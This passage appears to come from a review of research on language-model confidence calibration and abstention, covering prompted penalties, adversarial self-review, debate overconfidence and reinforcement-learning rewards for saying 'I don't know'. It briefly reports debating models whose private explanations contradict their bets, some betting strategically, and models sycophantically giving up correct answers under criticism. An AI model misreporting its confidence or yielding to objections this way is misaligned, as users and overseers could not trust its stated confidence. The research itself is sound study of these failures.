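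Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, ran a similar study on 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1. They tested penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100, and a prompt with no penalty, and told the models to maximise their expected reward. No model abstained on any of 1,273 medical exam questions. The most accurate model got about 6% of them wrong, so with a penalty of 25 it would lose about half a point per question on average. On GSM8K, abstention was also close to zero.

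In one example with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 reached the right decision and then dropped it. It noted that a word problem about salaries was ambiguous and wrote that the safest reply was "I don't know". It then considered what it would say if forced to choose, and gave an incorrect number.

On the graduate-level science questions, by contrast, the penalty made models decline more often. GPT-4o declined 4.9% of them with no penalty and 20.8% with a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek's chat model went from 1.6% to 10.9%. Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts can't override training that rewards any answer over none, and they then train models with the same penalties, which a later section covers. Their science results suggest a weaker conclusion, that some models respond to the penalty on hard questions, but far too little. With a penalty of 100, answering makes sense only if a model is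 at least 99% sure.

### A prompt that did change what models answered

Zong and colleagues got a much larger effect with I-CALM, a prompt with three parts. It asks for a confidence between 0 and 1, states a score of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know", and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. Because "I don't know" scores 0.4 instead of 0, answering is worthwhile only when its expected score, p − (1 − p), is at least 0.4, which means the probability p of being right must be at least 0.7.

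The researchers used a two-stage test to check whether the model declined questions it would have answered wrongly. When the model said "I don't know", it also had to give its best guess, which they graded.

With the full prompt, GPT-5 mini answered about 56 of every 100 PopQA questions and got about 36 right and 20 wrong. Of the 44 it declined, its best guess was wrong on about 35 and right on about 9. So it held back 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones. The difference between these shares, about 44 points, measures how well the model chose what to decline. It would be 0 for a model that declined at random and 100 for one that declined every wrong answer and no right ones.

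The researchers also removed each part of the prompt in turn:

| Prompt for GPT-5 mini on PopQA | Questions answered | Wrong among answers given | Wrong minus right answers withheld (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 53% | 4 |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 29% | 22% | 35 |
| Full I-CALM prompt | 56% | 36% | 44 |
| I-CALM without payoffs | 76% | 43% | 33 |
| I-CALM without confidence | 25% | 26% | 30 |
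| I-CALM without principles | 69% | 42% | 38 |

Including payoffs and principles in the prompt made the model decline more questions. Asking for its confidence made it decline fewer and kept it from declining questions it could answer. The prompt didn't add to what the model knew, since about 55% of its answers, counting its best guesses, were wrong with or without the principles.

However, the model did not work out the threshold. It responded to the presence of a reward for abstaining, but only weakly to the reward's size. With a penalty of 1, no reward for abstaining and without the principles, GPT-5 mini answered 85% of the questions. A reward of 0.2 for abstaining reduced this to 69%. Raising the reward to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 gave 69%, 68% and 65%, even though the threshold rose from 0.6 to 0.9. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 also left the figure at about 69%. When abstaining earned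 40 points and a right answer only 1, the model should never have answered, but its results imply that it still answered about 43% of the questions.

GPT-5 mini also did poorly under the announced rules. With the full prompt, it earned 4,823 points over all of PopQA, fewer than the 5,707 it would have earned by answering "I don't know" to every question.

In some cases, a threshold applied outside the model worked about as well as I-CALM. The researchers asked the model for its confidence without mentioning payoffs or principles, then kept the most confident answers, matching the number given under I-CALM. For GPT-5 mini, 32% of the answers kept were wrong, compared with 36% under I-CALM. The two methods were nearly equal for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. I-CALM was clearly better for the older Llama 3 8B, with 52% of answers wrong compared with 57% for the threshold.

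I-CALM's effect also depended on the questions. On TriviaQA, an easier set of trivia questions, the stronger models' error rates barely changed. On the much harder SimpleQA Verified, GPT-5 mini answered 74% of the questions and got 87% of those wrong, the same error rate as without the prompt. It declined fewer questions there than on PopQA, even though it could answer far fewer of them correctly.

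### Why the results disagree

The three studies differ in several ways at once.

| | Wang and colleagues | Mohamadi and colleagues | Zong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 10, including GPT-5-mini | 11, including GPT-4o | 5, including GPT-5 mini |
| Questions | Expert exam, science, mathematics | Medicine, science, mathematics | Short facts |
| Penalty for an error | 0.1 to 100 | 1 to 100 | Mostly 0 or 1 |
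| Reward for abstaining | 0 | 0 | Mostly 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Best guess after abstaining | No | No | Yes |
| Questions declined | Almost none | 0 to 21% | 44% (GPT-5 mini, PopQA) |

All three studies varied the size of the penalty, and none found that models adjust their threshold as they should. Their results differ on whether a prompt can make models abstain at all.

The most obvious prompt change is to offer a reward for abstaining, which Zong and colleagues tested. On PopQA, a reward of 0.4 raised the share of questions that GPT-5 mini declined from 15% to 31%, but raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's share only from 15% to 16%. Adding the principles raised the shares to 44% for GPT-5 mini and 29% for Gemini. Both parts of the prompt therefore matter, but how much depends on the model.

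The payoffs can't be the whole explanation for why abstention is easier in the PopQA experiments. GPT-5 mini declined 15% of PopQA questions under scoring like RiskEval's, with a penalty of 1 and no reward for abstaining. It declined 71% when the prompt didn't mention points and only allowed "I don't know". Mohamadi and colleagues also allowed "I don't know" in their prompt without penalties, but got almost no abstention on mathematics.

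The choice of model probably isn't the reason, because RiskEval also included GPT-5-mini and it behaved like the other models. But the two papers may not have tested the same model, since I-CALM's appendix gives the identifier of GPT-5.5 for the model it calls GPT-5 mini. I-CALM also ran that model with minimal reasoning, and nobody has tested whether more reasoning would change the result.

The kind of question is a more likely cause. A model may find it easier to recognise that it has never come across an obscure film director than that its ten-step calculation contains a mistake. In each of two studies, the same prompt led a model to abstain at very different rates on different sets of questions. GPT-4o abstained on none of the medical questions but 21% of the science questions, and GPT-5 mini abstained on 26% of SimpleQA Verified but 44% of PopQA. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the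 pattern, since SimpleQA Verified is harder than PopQA. But none of the studies ran one prompt on both obscure facts and exam problems, so the comparison between those two kinds of question remains indirect.

In every I-CALM prompt that allowed abstention, the model could say "I don't know" and still give a best guess in the same reply. In the other two studies, abstaining meant giving no answer. Nobody has tested the effect of this difference. If post-training has trained models to avoid replies without an answer, I-CALM's format removes that obstacle to abstaining, because the reply always contains one. Running RiskEval's questions with and without a request for a best guess would show how much this matters. If the effect is large, a developer who uses such a prompt has to hide the guess from users, who would otherwise read the answer that the model was supposed to withhold.

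A developer can check a model by running the same questions with penalties of 1 and 100 for wrong answers. If the model declines the same share of questions both times, the size of the penalty isn't affecting its decisions, and it's better to apply the threshold for answering in the software that calls the model.

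## Making the model look for reasons it is wrong

Another kind of prompt has the model argue against its own answer before it says how confident it is. The idea comes from psychology, where experiments on people suggested why it should reduce overconfidence and how it can fall short.

### Reasons against one's own answer

People may be overconfident because, once they lean towards an answer, they mostly think of evidence that supports it. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) tested this explanation with two-option questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. Each participant answered ten questions by choosing an option and stating a probability between 50% and 100% that it was right. For another ten, they first had to write down every reason they could find for and against each option.

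Listing reasons cut participants' overconfidence, the gap between their average confidence and their accuracy, from 9.1 points to 2.8. Average confidence fell from 72.0% to 69.7%, and accuracy rose from 62.9% to 66.9%. The rise in accuracy accounts for almost two thirds of the improvement, but with 68 participants that rise could be due to chance.

To find out which reasons mattered, the researchers had 200 other people choose an answer and then write one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. The table compares their results on these questions with their results on questions they answered without writing reasons. The calibration gap is the average squared difference between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence, so lower is better.

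| Reasons written | Overconfidence (points) | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| One for the answer | 9.8 → 9.4 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One against the answer | 7.4 → 5.2 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 → 5.7 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Only writing a reason against the answer produced a statistically significant improvement in calibration, although the gap fell by the same 0.006 in the group that wrote one reason for and one against. The difference from writing only a supporting reason is clearer, and it suggests that extra effort alone doesn't help. Koriat and colleagues conclude that people already think of supporting reasons without being asked, so writing one down adds nothing.

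People struggled to object to their own answers. Of the 66 who had to write a reason against their answer, 11 wrote only or mostly reasons for it, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. When people wrote one reason for and one against, the objection often only qualified the supporting reason.

Participants' ratings of their reasons show a limit of the method. In the first experiment, confidence in an answer rose with the strength of the first reason for it (a correlation of 0.66) but was unrelated to the strength of the first reason against it (−0.02). Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to write objections makes people less sure in general, but that they still base their confidence in each answer on the evidence for it. If so, the part of the benefit that comes from lower confidence reflects a general drop, not a better sense of which answers are wrong.

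Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested a related instruction but measured bias in judgement rather than calibration. People evaluated new evidence on social issues in one experiment and tested their impressions of someone's personality in the other. Considering the opposite possibility corrected their bias more than being told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This worked both when people were explicitly told to do it and when the materials made the opposite possibility easier to notice. Asking a model for specific objections might likewise reduce overconfidence more than asking it to be careful.

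Having a language model write an objection to its answer can be expected to have some effect on its confidence estimate, because the objection becomes part of the input to that estimate. Whether this makes the estimate more accurate or just lower has to be tested.

### Two debaters who both expect to win

In a debate, an opponent supplies the objections to the model's case. Prasad and Nguyen (2025) studied how this affects confidence in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*. They had ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, debate six policy motions over three rounds: an opening, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, the model bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory and explained the bet, with both hidden from its opponent.

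The two sides wrote their openings before seeing each other's arguments. In later rounds, each saw every earlier speech but not the one its opponent was writing at the same time.

In 60 debates between different models, the debaters' average confidence that they would win rose from 72.9% after the openings to 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% after the closings. Calibrated debaters would have averaged 50% throughout, since only one side can win. In 61.7% of these debates, both sides finished at least 75% confident.

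To check whether each model simply believed it was better than its opponent, Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves and told them in the prompt that the opponent was equally capable. Opening confidence was lower, at 64.1%, but rose by a similar amount, to 75.2%. Making the bets visible to both sides changed almost nothing.

Prasad and Nguyen cite an earlier study in which college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average, so people are overconfident about debates too. But the debaters' estimates varied far more, with a standard deviation of 35 points, compared with 8 for the models' opening bets in debates between different models. Prasad and Nguyen found no link between the ten models' overconfidence and their size, benchmark scores or whether they were built for step-by-step reasoning.

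The setup may have contributed to the rise. When a model placed its second or third bet, it had read one more of its own speeches than of its opponent's. Rebuttals also had to include a section headed "Why We Prevail", and closings had to explain why any lost points did not undermine the case. Although rebuttals had to cover weak points as well, the models had just written out reasons for their own victory when they estimated its probability. Writing supporting reasons had not improved the calibration of the people in the 1980 study either. A calibrated debater would allow for the effect of the setup, but a different template might have produced a smaller rise.

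### What the debate remedies changed

Prasad and Nguyen tried four ways to restrain the debaters. The table shows average confidence in every version of the experiment.

| Version | After opening (%) | After closing (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 83.3 | 10.3 |
| Copies of one model | 64.1 | 75.2 | 11.1 |
| Copies, with visible bets | 63.5 | 74.2 | 10.7 |
| Remedy: stating that the chance is exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 | 7.1 |
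| Remedy: asking why the opponent could win | 67.0 | 70.1 | 3.1 |
| Remedy: perspective change | 71.0 | 76.7 | 5.7 |
| Remedy: calling the opponent highly skilled | 63.9 | 70.6 | 6.7 |

Telling models their chance of winning gave the lowest confidence at both the start and end of the debate, and no debate ended with both sides above 75%. But the opening figure mostly reflects models repeating the number in the prompt. o3-mini bet exactly 50 every time, while GPT-4o mini averaged 57 and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 36, and these deviations happened to cancel out. Confidence then rose, mainly in the rebuttal round. This method also requires knowing the true chance, which is possible when a model debates a copy of itself but not when two different models debate.

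The prompt closest to the psychologists' method told the model to think through why it would win, "but also explicitly consider why your opponent could win". With this prompt, the debaters' confidence rose by 3.1 points during the debate, the smallest rise. But they began at 67.0%, higher than the copies' 64.1% without the prompt, and by the end the two sides' estimates summed to about 140%.

One possible explanation is that the prompt asks for reasons for both winning and losing, with winning first. When people wrote just one reason of each kind, their calibration did not improve significantly. Asking only for the opponent's best case would be closer to what did help in 1980, which was having people write a single objection. Another possible explanation is that, at the first bet, a model has to imagine an opposing case it hasn't seen yet.

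The perspective-change prompt has the model reason from a different person's point of view. Prasad and Nguyen took it from another group's method for subjective questions. With this prompt, confidence rose by only 5.7 points, but it started at 71.0%. They suspect that a third-person view is less useful in a two-sided contest than thinking directly about oneself and one's opponent.

Telling debaters that their opponent was highly skilled, when it was really a copy of the same model, barely affected their opening bets. A debater who believed the claim should have put its chance of winning below 50%. Bets then rose by 6.7 points, less than usual. Even if this prompt worked better, a model that adjusted correctly to the false claim would end up with the wrong probability.

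These comparisons rest on small samples. Each model supplied about 12 bets per round in each of the four main versions, so the averages over all ten models are much more reliable than any one model's figure. Prasad and Nguyen ran the experiments between February and May 2025 on models from 2024 and early 2025. All of those models now have stronger successors, so the size of the effect in current models could be quite different.

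The researchers also had no reliable record of who won. They used six AI judges, which agreed unanimously on only 38.3% of the debates and sometimes gave different verdicts on identical transcripts. The side opposing the motion won about 70% of the time. The finding of overconfidence doesn't depend on these verdicts, because the two sides' chances of winning sum to 100% regardless. But without reliable verdicts, the bets can't be used to test whether more confident debaters won more often, or whether any remedy made confidence more informative.

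The private explanations give another reason to doubt what the bets measure. When an explanation contained a number, it disagreed with the bet 9.4% of the time in debates between different models, 17.6% in debates between copies of the same model, and 20.4% when both sides could see the bets. Some models wrote that they were betting strategically. A bet can therefore reflect strategy as well as the model's estimate, which matters for the scoring rules covered in a later section.

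### Asking a coding agent to find the bugs

Automated tests can check whether a model's code is correct, so researchers can use software tasks to measure how searching for errors affects both calibration and discrimination. Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which an agent edits an existing program, changing an average of 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 on 27% and Gemini 3 Pro on 22%.

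A second agent running on the same model then reviewed each finished patch (a proposed change to the code) and estimated the probability that it worked. The reviewer could read and search the code but not run it. Its instructions in the standard review were to judge whether the patch was correct, while in the adversarial review they were to find problems, such as edge cases and gaps, and report them before giving a probability.

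| Model | Review | Average confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Standard | 73% | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Find the bugs | 61% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Standard | 77% | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Find the bugs | 62% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Standard | 61% | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Find the bugs | 47% | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

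The new prompt improved calibration for all three models. The share of failed patches that reviewers rated at 70% or higher fell from 72% to 45%, but the reviewers were still overconfident by 20 to 40 points on average. Using each model's overall success rate as the estimate for every patch would have given Brier scores of about 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, better than the scores from any of the reviews.

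The adversarial prompt can help a reviewer find a flaw. One patch was meant to make OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, include a certain identifier in its search results, but it failed. The standard reviewer saw a plausible one-line addition and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The adversarial reviewer followed the data further, found that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%. But the adversarial reviewer doesn't always find the flaw. On another failed patch, it noted "minor concerns" and gave 85%, compared with the standard reviewer's 92%.

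For GPT-5.2-Codex, the improvement came from lowering confidence almost equally on patches that worked (11 points) and patches that failed (12 points), and AUROC did not improve. Recalibrating the standard reviews reduced ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the adversarial prompt. The paper doesn't mention fitting the recalibration on separate tasks, so the true error may be higher than 0.01, but the gap is very large. AUROC was still 0.58, though, so the recalibrated estimates would do little to help a developer find the bad patches.

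In the other two models, the drop in confidence showed signs of tracking whether the patch worked. Gemini's confidence fell by 18 points on failed patches and 5 on working ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. AUROC rose for both. Neither difference is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude), which is unsurprising with only 22 and 27 successes. The result is worth repeating on several hundred tasks before anyone relies on it.

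The adversarial review cost $0.52 per task and the standard one $0.23, because the agent took about 23 steps instead of 13. The study had no standard review of the same length, so some of the benefit may come from the longer look at the code rather than the search for faults. A developer whose model behaves like GPT-5.2-Codex would do better to keep the cheaper review and recalibrate it. If the model behaves like Claude Opus 4.5, the extra 29 cents may buy a better ranking of patches, and recalibration can then remove the remaining overconfidence.

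### When seeing more of the work doesn't help

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for an estimate before the coding agent started, when the reviewer had only the task and the existing code. These early estimates separated successes from failures slightly better than the standard reviews did, with an AUROC of 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude and 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini. None of the differences is significant on its own.

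The researchers suggest that seeing a finished patch makes reviewers focus on how plausible it looks rather than how hard the task is. In a task for the web browser qutebrowser, the early estimate of the chance of success was 45%, with a warning that the agent would have to know an exact setting name without looking it up. A reviewer who saw the patch found its logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed. An instruction to find bugs may work partly by countering this effect, since it raised AUROC for Claude and Gemini to at least the level of the early estimates.

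A model can also become less confident without getting better at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones. When reviewers looked at the coding agent's progress a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, Claude's average confidence fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, ending below its actual success rate of 27%. Its confidence fell in 97% of runs, and the average drop was slightly larger in runs that succeeded (46 points) than in runs that failed (38). Average confidence alone would have made this look like a correction of severe overconfidence.

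Combining the early estimate with the standard review gave mixed results for GPT-5.2-Codex. Taking the lower of the two reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.32, close to the adversarial prompt's 0.30. Taking the higher gave an AUROC of 0.68, the best for that model, but left ECE at 0.44. A developer who plans to recalibrate anyway might prefer the higher estimate despite its greater overconfidence, if its AUROC advantage holds in a larger test.

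Models reviewing patches did not consistently favour their own. On 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches a 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. GPT's patches succeeded more often over the full set of tasks, so part of both gaps may be justified. Every pairing of reviewer and model reviewed was overconfident, so having another company's model do the review wouldn't have eliminated the overconfidence.

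### "Could you be wrong?"

The simplest version of the method is to ask the model a follow-up question. Hills (2025) argues in *Could you be wrong* that models can produce many objections to their own answers but do so only when prompted. He demonstrates this with three ChatGPT-4o conversations.

In the first example, the model had to assign each word in a list to "Sara" or "John". It gave Sara "home", "children" and "wedding", and John "salary", "office" and "career". When asked "Could you be wrong?", it replied that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes and offered to revise the list.

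The second conversation used a multiple-choice question about a disease of the Glianorex, an organ researchers invented to test whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge. The options included "I don't know or cannot answer", but the model picked an answer that resembled a diagnosis and justified it by analogy with real medicine. It wrote that the disorder seemed to be fictional only after the follow-up.

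The third was about the "too much choice" effect, the idea that people choose less readily or are less satisfied when they have more options. The model first described the effect as established. When Hills asked whether it could be wrong, the model brought up failed replications and critical reviews. An analysis of 50 experiments had found an average effect of almost zero.

Hills ran each conversation more than ten times with similar results, and found comparable behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Asking the question takes a user one line of typing and can expose missing evidence. Its effect on calibration is much less clear, because Hills did not collect confidence estimates and all three first answers had a real flaw. ChatGPT began each reply by agreeing that it could be wrong, which is true of almost any answer. If it would respond the same way to a correct answer,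 its agreement is uninformative and only the specific objections are useful.

A fair test would ask the model why it might be wrong after both right and wrong answers, then compare how far its confidence falls in each case. The model may also replace right answers with wrong ones, so the test should count changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right.

### Clinging to an answer and giving in to criticism

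Models can be too slow to change their own answers and yet give too much weight to someone else's objection. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) separated the two tendencies in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They gave Gemma 3 12B two-option questions about the latitude of cities and measured its confidence from recalibrated token probabilities. A second prompt offered advice supposedly from another model, along with that model's accuracy, and asked for a final answer. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. The prompt either showed Gemma its first answer or hid it.

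A language model has no memory of a reply that is missing from its input, so the experiment could hide Gemma's first answer by leaving it out. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was included in the input and 32.5% of the time when it wasn't. When the answer was included and the advice was blank, Gemma never changed it.

The researchers compared Gemma's final confidence in its first answer with the value that Bayes' rule gives. If the model's initial confidence is p and an adviser with accuracy r disagrees, the new confidence should be

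p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]

For example, a model that is 80% confident should drop to about 63% when an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. It should keep its answer, since 63% is still more than half. In general, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

The table shows how far Gemma's confidence was above or below the correct value, in percentage points.

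| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +21 |
| Agrees | +5 | +9 |
| Disagrees | −30 | +9 |

With the answer hidden and no advice, confidence was almost exactly right. Showing the answer raised confidence by 21 points, although it gave the model no new evidence. When the answer was hidden, disagreement lowered confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have, while agreement raised it only about 1.1 times as much as it should have. When the answer was visible and the adviser disagreed, the two errors partly cancelled, and confidence was slightly too high.

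Gemma overreacted so strongly that even useless advice changed its answers. On a question with two options, an adviser who is right half the time provides no information. But when Gemma's initial answer was hidden from it, it usually switched after such advice unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. With an adviser who was right 60% of the time, this threshold rose to 92%, when it should have been 60%.

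Gemma did not simply copy the visible answer. In an easy task about even numbers, the researchers planted a wrong answer as the model's own, and Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the visible answer was its real one. The effect of seeing the answer depended on who appeared to have written it. When the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model, Gemma switched about as often whether the answer was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%). This fits the ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found and supports the same remedy, which is to present the answer as someone else's.

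GPT-4o and the larger Gemma 3 showed both tendencies. OpenAI's o1-preview also tended to keep visible answers, but Kumaran and colleagues couldn't measure its response to criticism because they had no access to its token probabilities. A small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all. These are old models, and the advice contained only a verdict and an accuracy figure, so stronger models that receive arguments may behave differently.

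Sycophancy from training on human preferences could explain why disagreement is given so much weight, though a purely sycophantic model should also give too much weight to agreement, which Gemma hardly did. The tendency to stick with a visible answer may also help explain why debaters grew more confident as their opponents argued against them, since each could see its own earlier speeches. The parallel is loose because the organiser assigns each debater a side and asks about winning rather than truth.

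The source of an objection therefore matters as much to developers as its content. A model may abandon correct answers if software hides its first answer and passes along a critic's verdict, but it may ignore justified criticism if the answer stays visible as its own. Attributing the answer to another model removes the bias toward it, but the model still gives too much weight to disagreement. Developers can test for that weakness by attaching false objections to questions the model has answered correctly and counting how many of those answers it gives up.

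## Training a model to abstain below a required confidence

A developer can also train a model to decide whether to answer. The user sets a confidence target, which is the minimum probability of being right that they require, and the model either answers or writes "I don't know". The model doesn't have to report its confidence as a number, and the software that calls it doesn't need its own threshold.

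### The payoff behind a confidence target

For a target p, the reward is:

Right answer: 1

Abstention: 0

Wrong answer: −p/(1 − p)

This is the scoring rule from the prompt experiments with the penalty λ set to p/(1 − p), so the threshold for answering is exactly p. If the model's chance of being right is q, answering earns (q − p)/(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when q exceeds p. With a target of 90%, an error loses 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. If the model has an 80% chance of being right, the expected reward for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should decline. With a 95% chance, the expected reward is +0.5, so it should answer.

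A model that followed the rule perfectly would answer only questions it had a chance above p of getting right, so its accuracy would exceed the target. Accuracy of 70% with a target of 10% is therefore not evidence that the model abstains well. Accuracy below the target always means that the model answered questions it should have declined.

Kalai and colleagues proposed this scheme in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Each question's instructions would state a confidence target and the penalty for a wrong answer. Targets of 50%, 75% and 90% correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. Some exams for people, such as India's JEE for engineering applicants, already deduct points for errors. They argue that the target should be stated because a hidden penalty favours whichever model happens to be cautious enough, whereas a model given the target can adapt to it.

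Stating a penalty in the prompt had little effect on most untrained models, but stating a confidence threshold may work somewhat better. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B abstained more as the instructed threshold rose, but weighted its own confidence only about two thirds as much as it should have.

### A single fixed penalty

The simplest training method uses the same penalty for every question. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, which corresponds to a required confidence of 50%. It used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards for the group more likely.

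Suppose a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer. If everything except a right answer scores −1, both get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. With the TruthRL reward, the abstention scores higher, so the model learns to abstain. When the group also contains a right answer, that answer scores highest, which discourages abstaining on questions the model can sometimes get right.

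Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions from CRAG, each with retrieved documents. They also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining.

| Training reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% |
| −1 for anything but a right answer | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
| TruthRL (0 for abstaining) | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |
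| −0.5 for abstaining | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 68% |
| +0.5 for abstaining | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 76% |

When the model was given documents, TruthRL more than halved its errors and increased the number of questions it got right. Without documents, errors still fell by more than half, but average accuracy over four sets of questions dropped from 32.1% to 31.0% for Llama and from 22.7% to 18.6% for a Qwen model.

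Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but they score models by right answers minus wrong ones, the same reward TruthRL trains on. If each error lost three points, as it does when the required confidence is 75%, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 for abstaining would score about 3 points per 100 questions, compared with −2 for TruthRL. A fixed reward suits one tolerance for error, so a user with a different tolerance needs a different model.

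### A separate model for each penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues accept this and train a separate model for each penalty, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested it 16 times on each of 2,538 other problems.

| Penalty for an error | Equivalent target | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among answered |
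|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half the errors and lowered the share of right answers by less than one point. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 also removed almost half of the remaining errors, but it lowered the share of right answers by 19 points. The researchers picked the best version of each model using the same problems they tested it on, so the results may look slightly better than they should.

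High penalties for wrong answers can stop a weak model from answering at all. On medical exam questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained without a penalty got 50% right. With a penalty of 5, it answered only 7% of the questions and got 87% of those right. With a penalty of 10, it declined 99.6% of them. Declining may have been the right policy, since at that penalty answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 91%, and none of the medical models was that accurate even on the questions it chose to answer. A similar model did much better on logic puzzles, but with a penalty of 20 it still abstained on all of them.

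Mohamadi and colleagues also combine the models in a cascade. Each question goes first to the model trained with a penalty of 10, whose answers are the most reliable. If that model abstains, the question passes to the one trained with a penalty of 5, and so on. On MATH, a cascade that stopped after the penalty-1 model got 88.5% of questions right and 6.9% wrong, using an average of 1.53 queries per question. The model trained without a penalty got as many right but 11.4% wrong.

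The penalty-1 model alone gave most of that benefit with a single query, getting 87.6% of questions right and 6.3% wrong. Continuing the cascade to the model with no penalty gave 90.0% right and 10.0% wrong. Taking the most common of four answers from the no-penalty model did about as well (90.2% and 9.7%), but needed four queries per question instead of 1.58.

Another option is to ask the same model again whenever it abstains, since its reasoning varies between attempts. On the logic puzzles, allowing up to 64 attempts raised the penalty-1 model's share of right answers from 77.5% to 92.5%. Abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, so errors must have risen from about 3% to 7%, which reverses part of the caution produced by training.

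### One model for many targets

A single model that follows whatever target the user states would be more practical than keeping several models. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this on MATH by drawing a penalty at random for each training question and stating it in the prompt. The model's abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separate models. It behaved much like a model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five penalties, as one would expect if the penalty stated in the prompt had little effect.

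In December 2025, Wu, Liu and colleagues reported a clearer failure in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with required-confidence targets drawn evenly between 0 and 100%, using the wording Kalai and colleagues had proposed. The model's abstention and error rates barely changed with the target. Even at a target of 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty, it declined questions and often got fewer right than a model with ordinary training. Wu and colleagues attributed this to noise from training on so many targets at once.

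Their other variants avoid showing the model a target. In one, the model reports a confidence c with its answer, and software uses the answer only if c is at least as high as the user's target. The training reward is the average payoff over all possible targets. To keep the penalty from growing without limit, they rescale the payoffs, which in effect gives 1 − p for a right answer and −p for a wrong one. The software would use the answer for every target from 0 to c, so the totals are:

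Right answer: c − c²/2

Wrong answer: −c²/2

Doubling these gives 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. Each is the ordinary reward, 1 if right and 0 if wrong, minus the squared error used in the Brier score. Training on the average target therefore rewards honest confidence. Another version gives extra weight to very low and very high targets. A third takes its confidence from the critic, a network that some reinforcement learning methods train alongside the model to predict its reward.

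The table shows results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The calibration error is a smoothed form of ECE that doesn't use bins.

| Model and source of confidence | Right | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B before this training | 29.1% | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Trained on correctness alone | 36.1% | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Reported confidence, all targets equal | 39.5% | 0.18 | 0.90 |
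| Reported confidence, extreme targets favoured | 36.4% | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Critic | 38.7% | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 68.0% | 0.16 | 0.71 |

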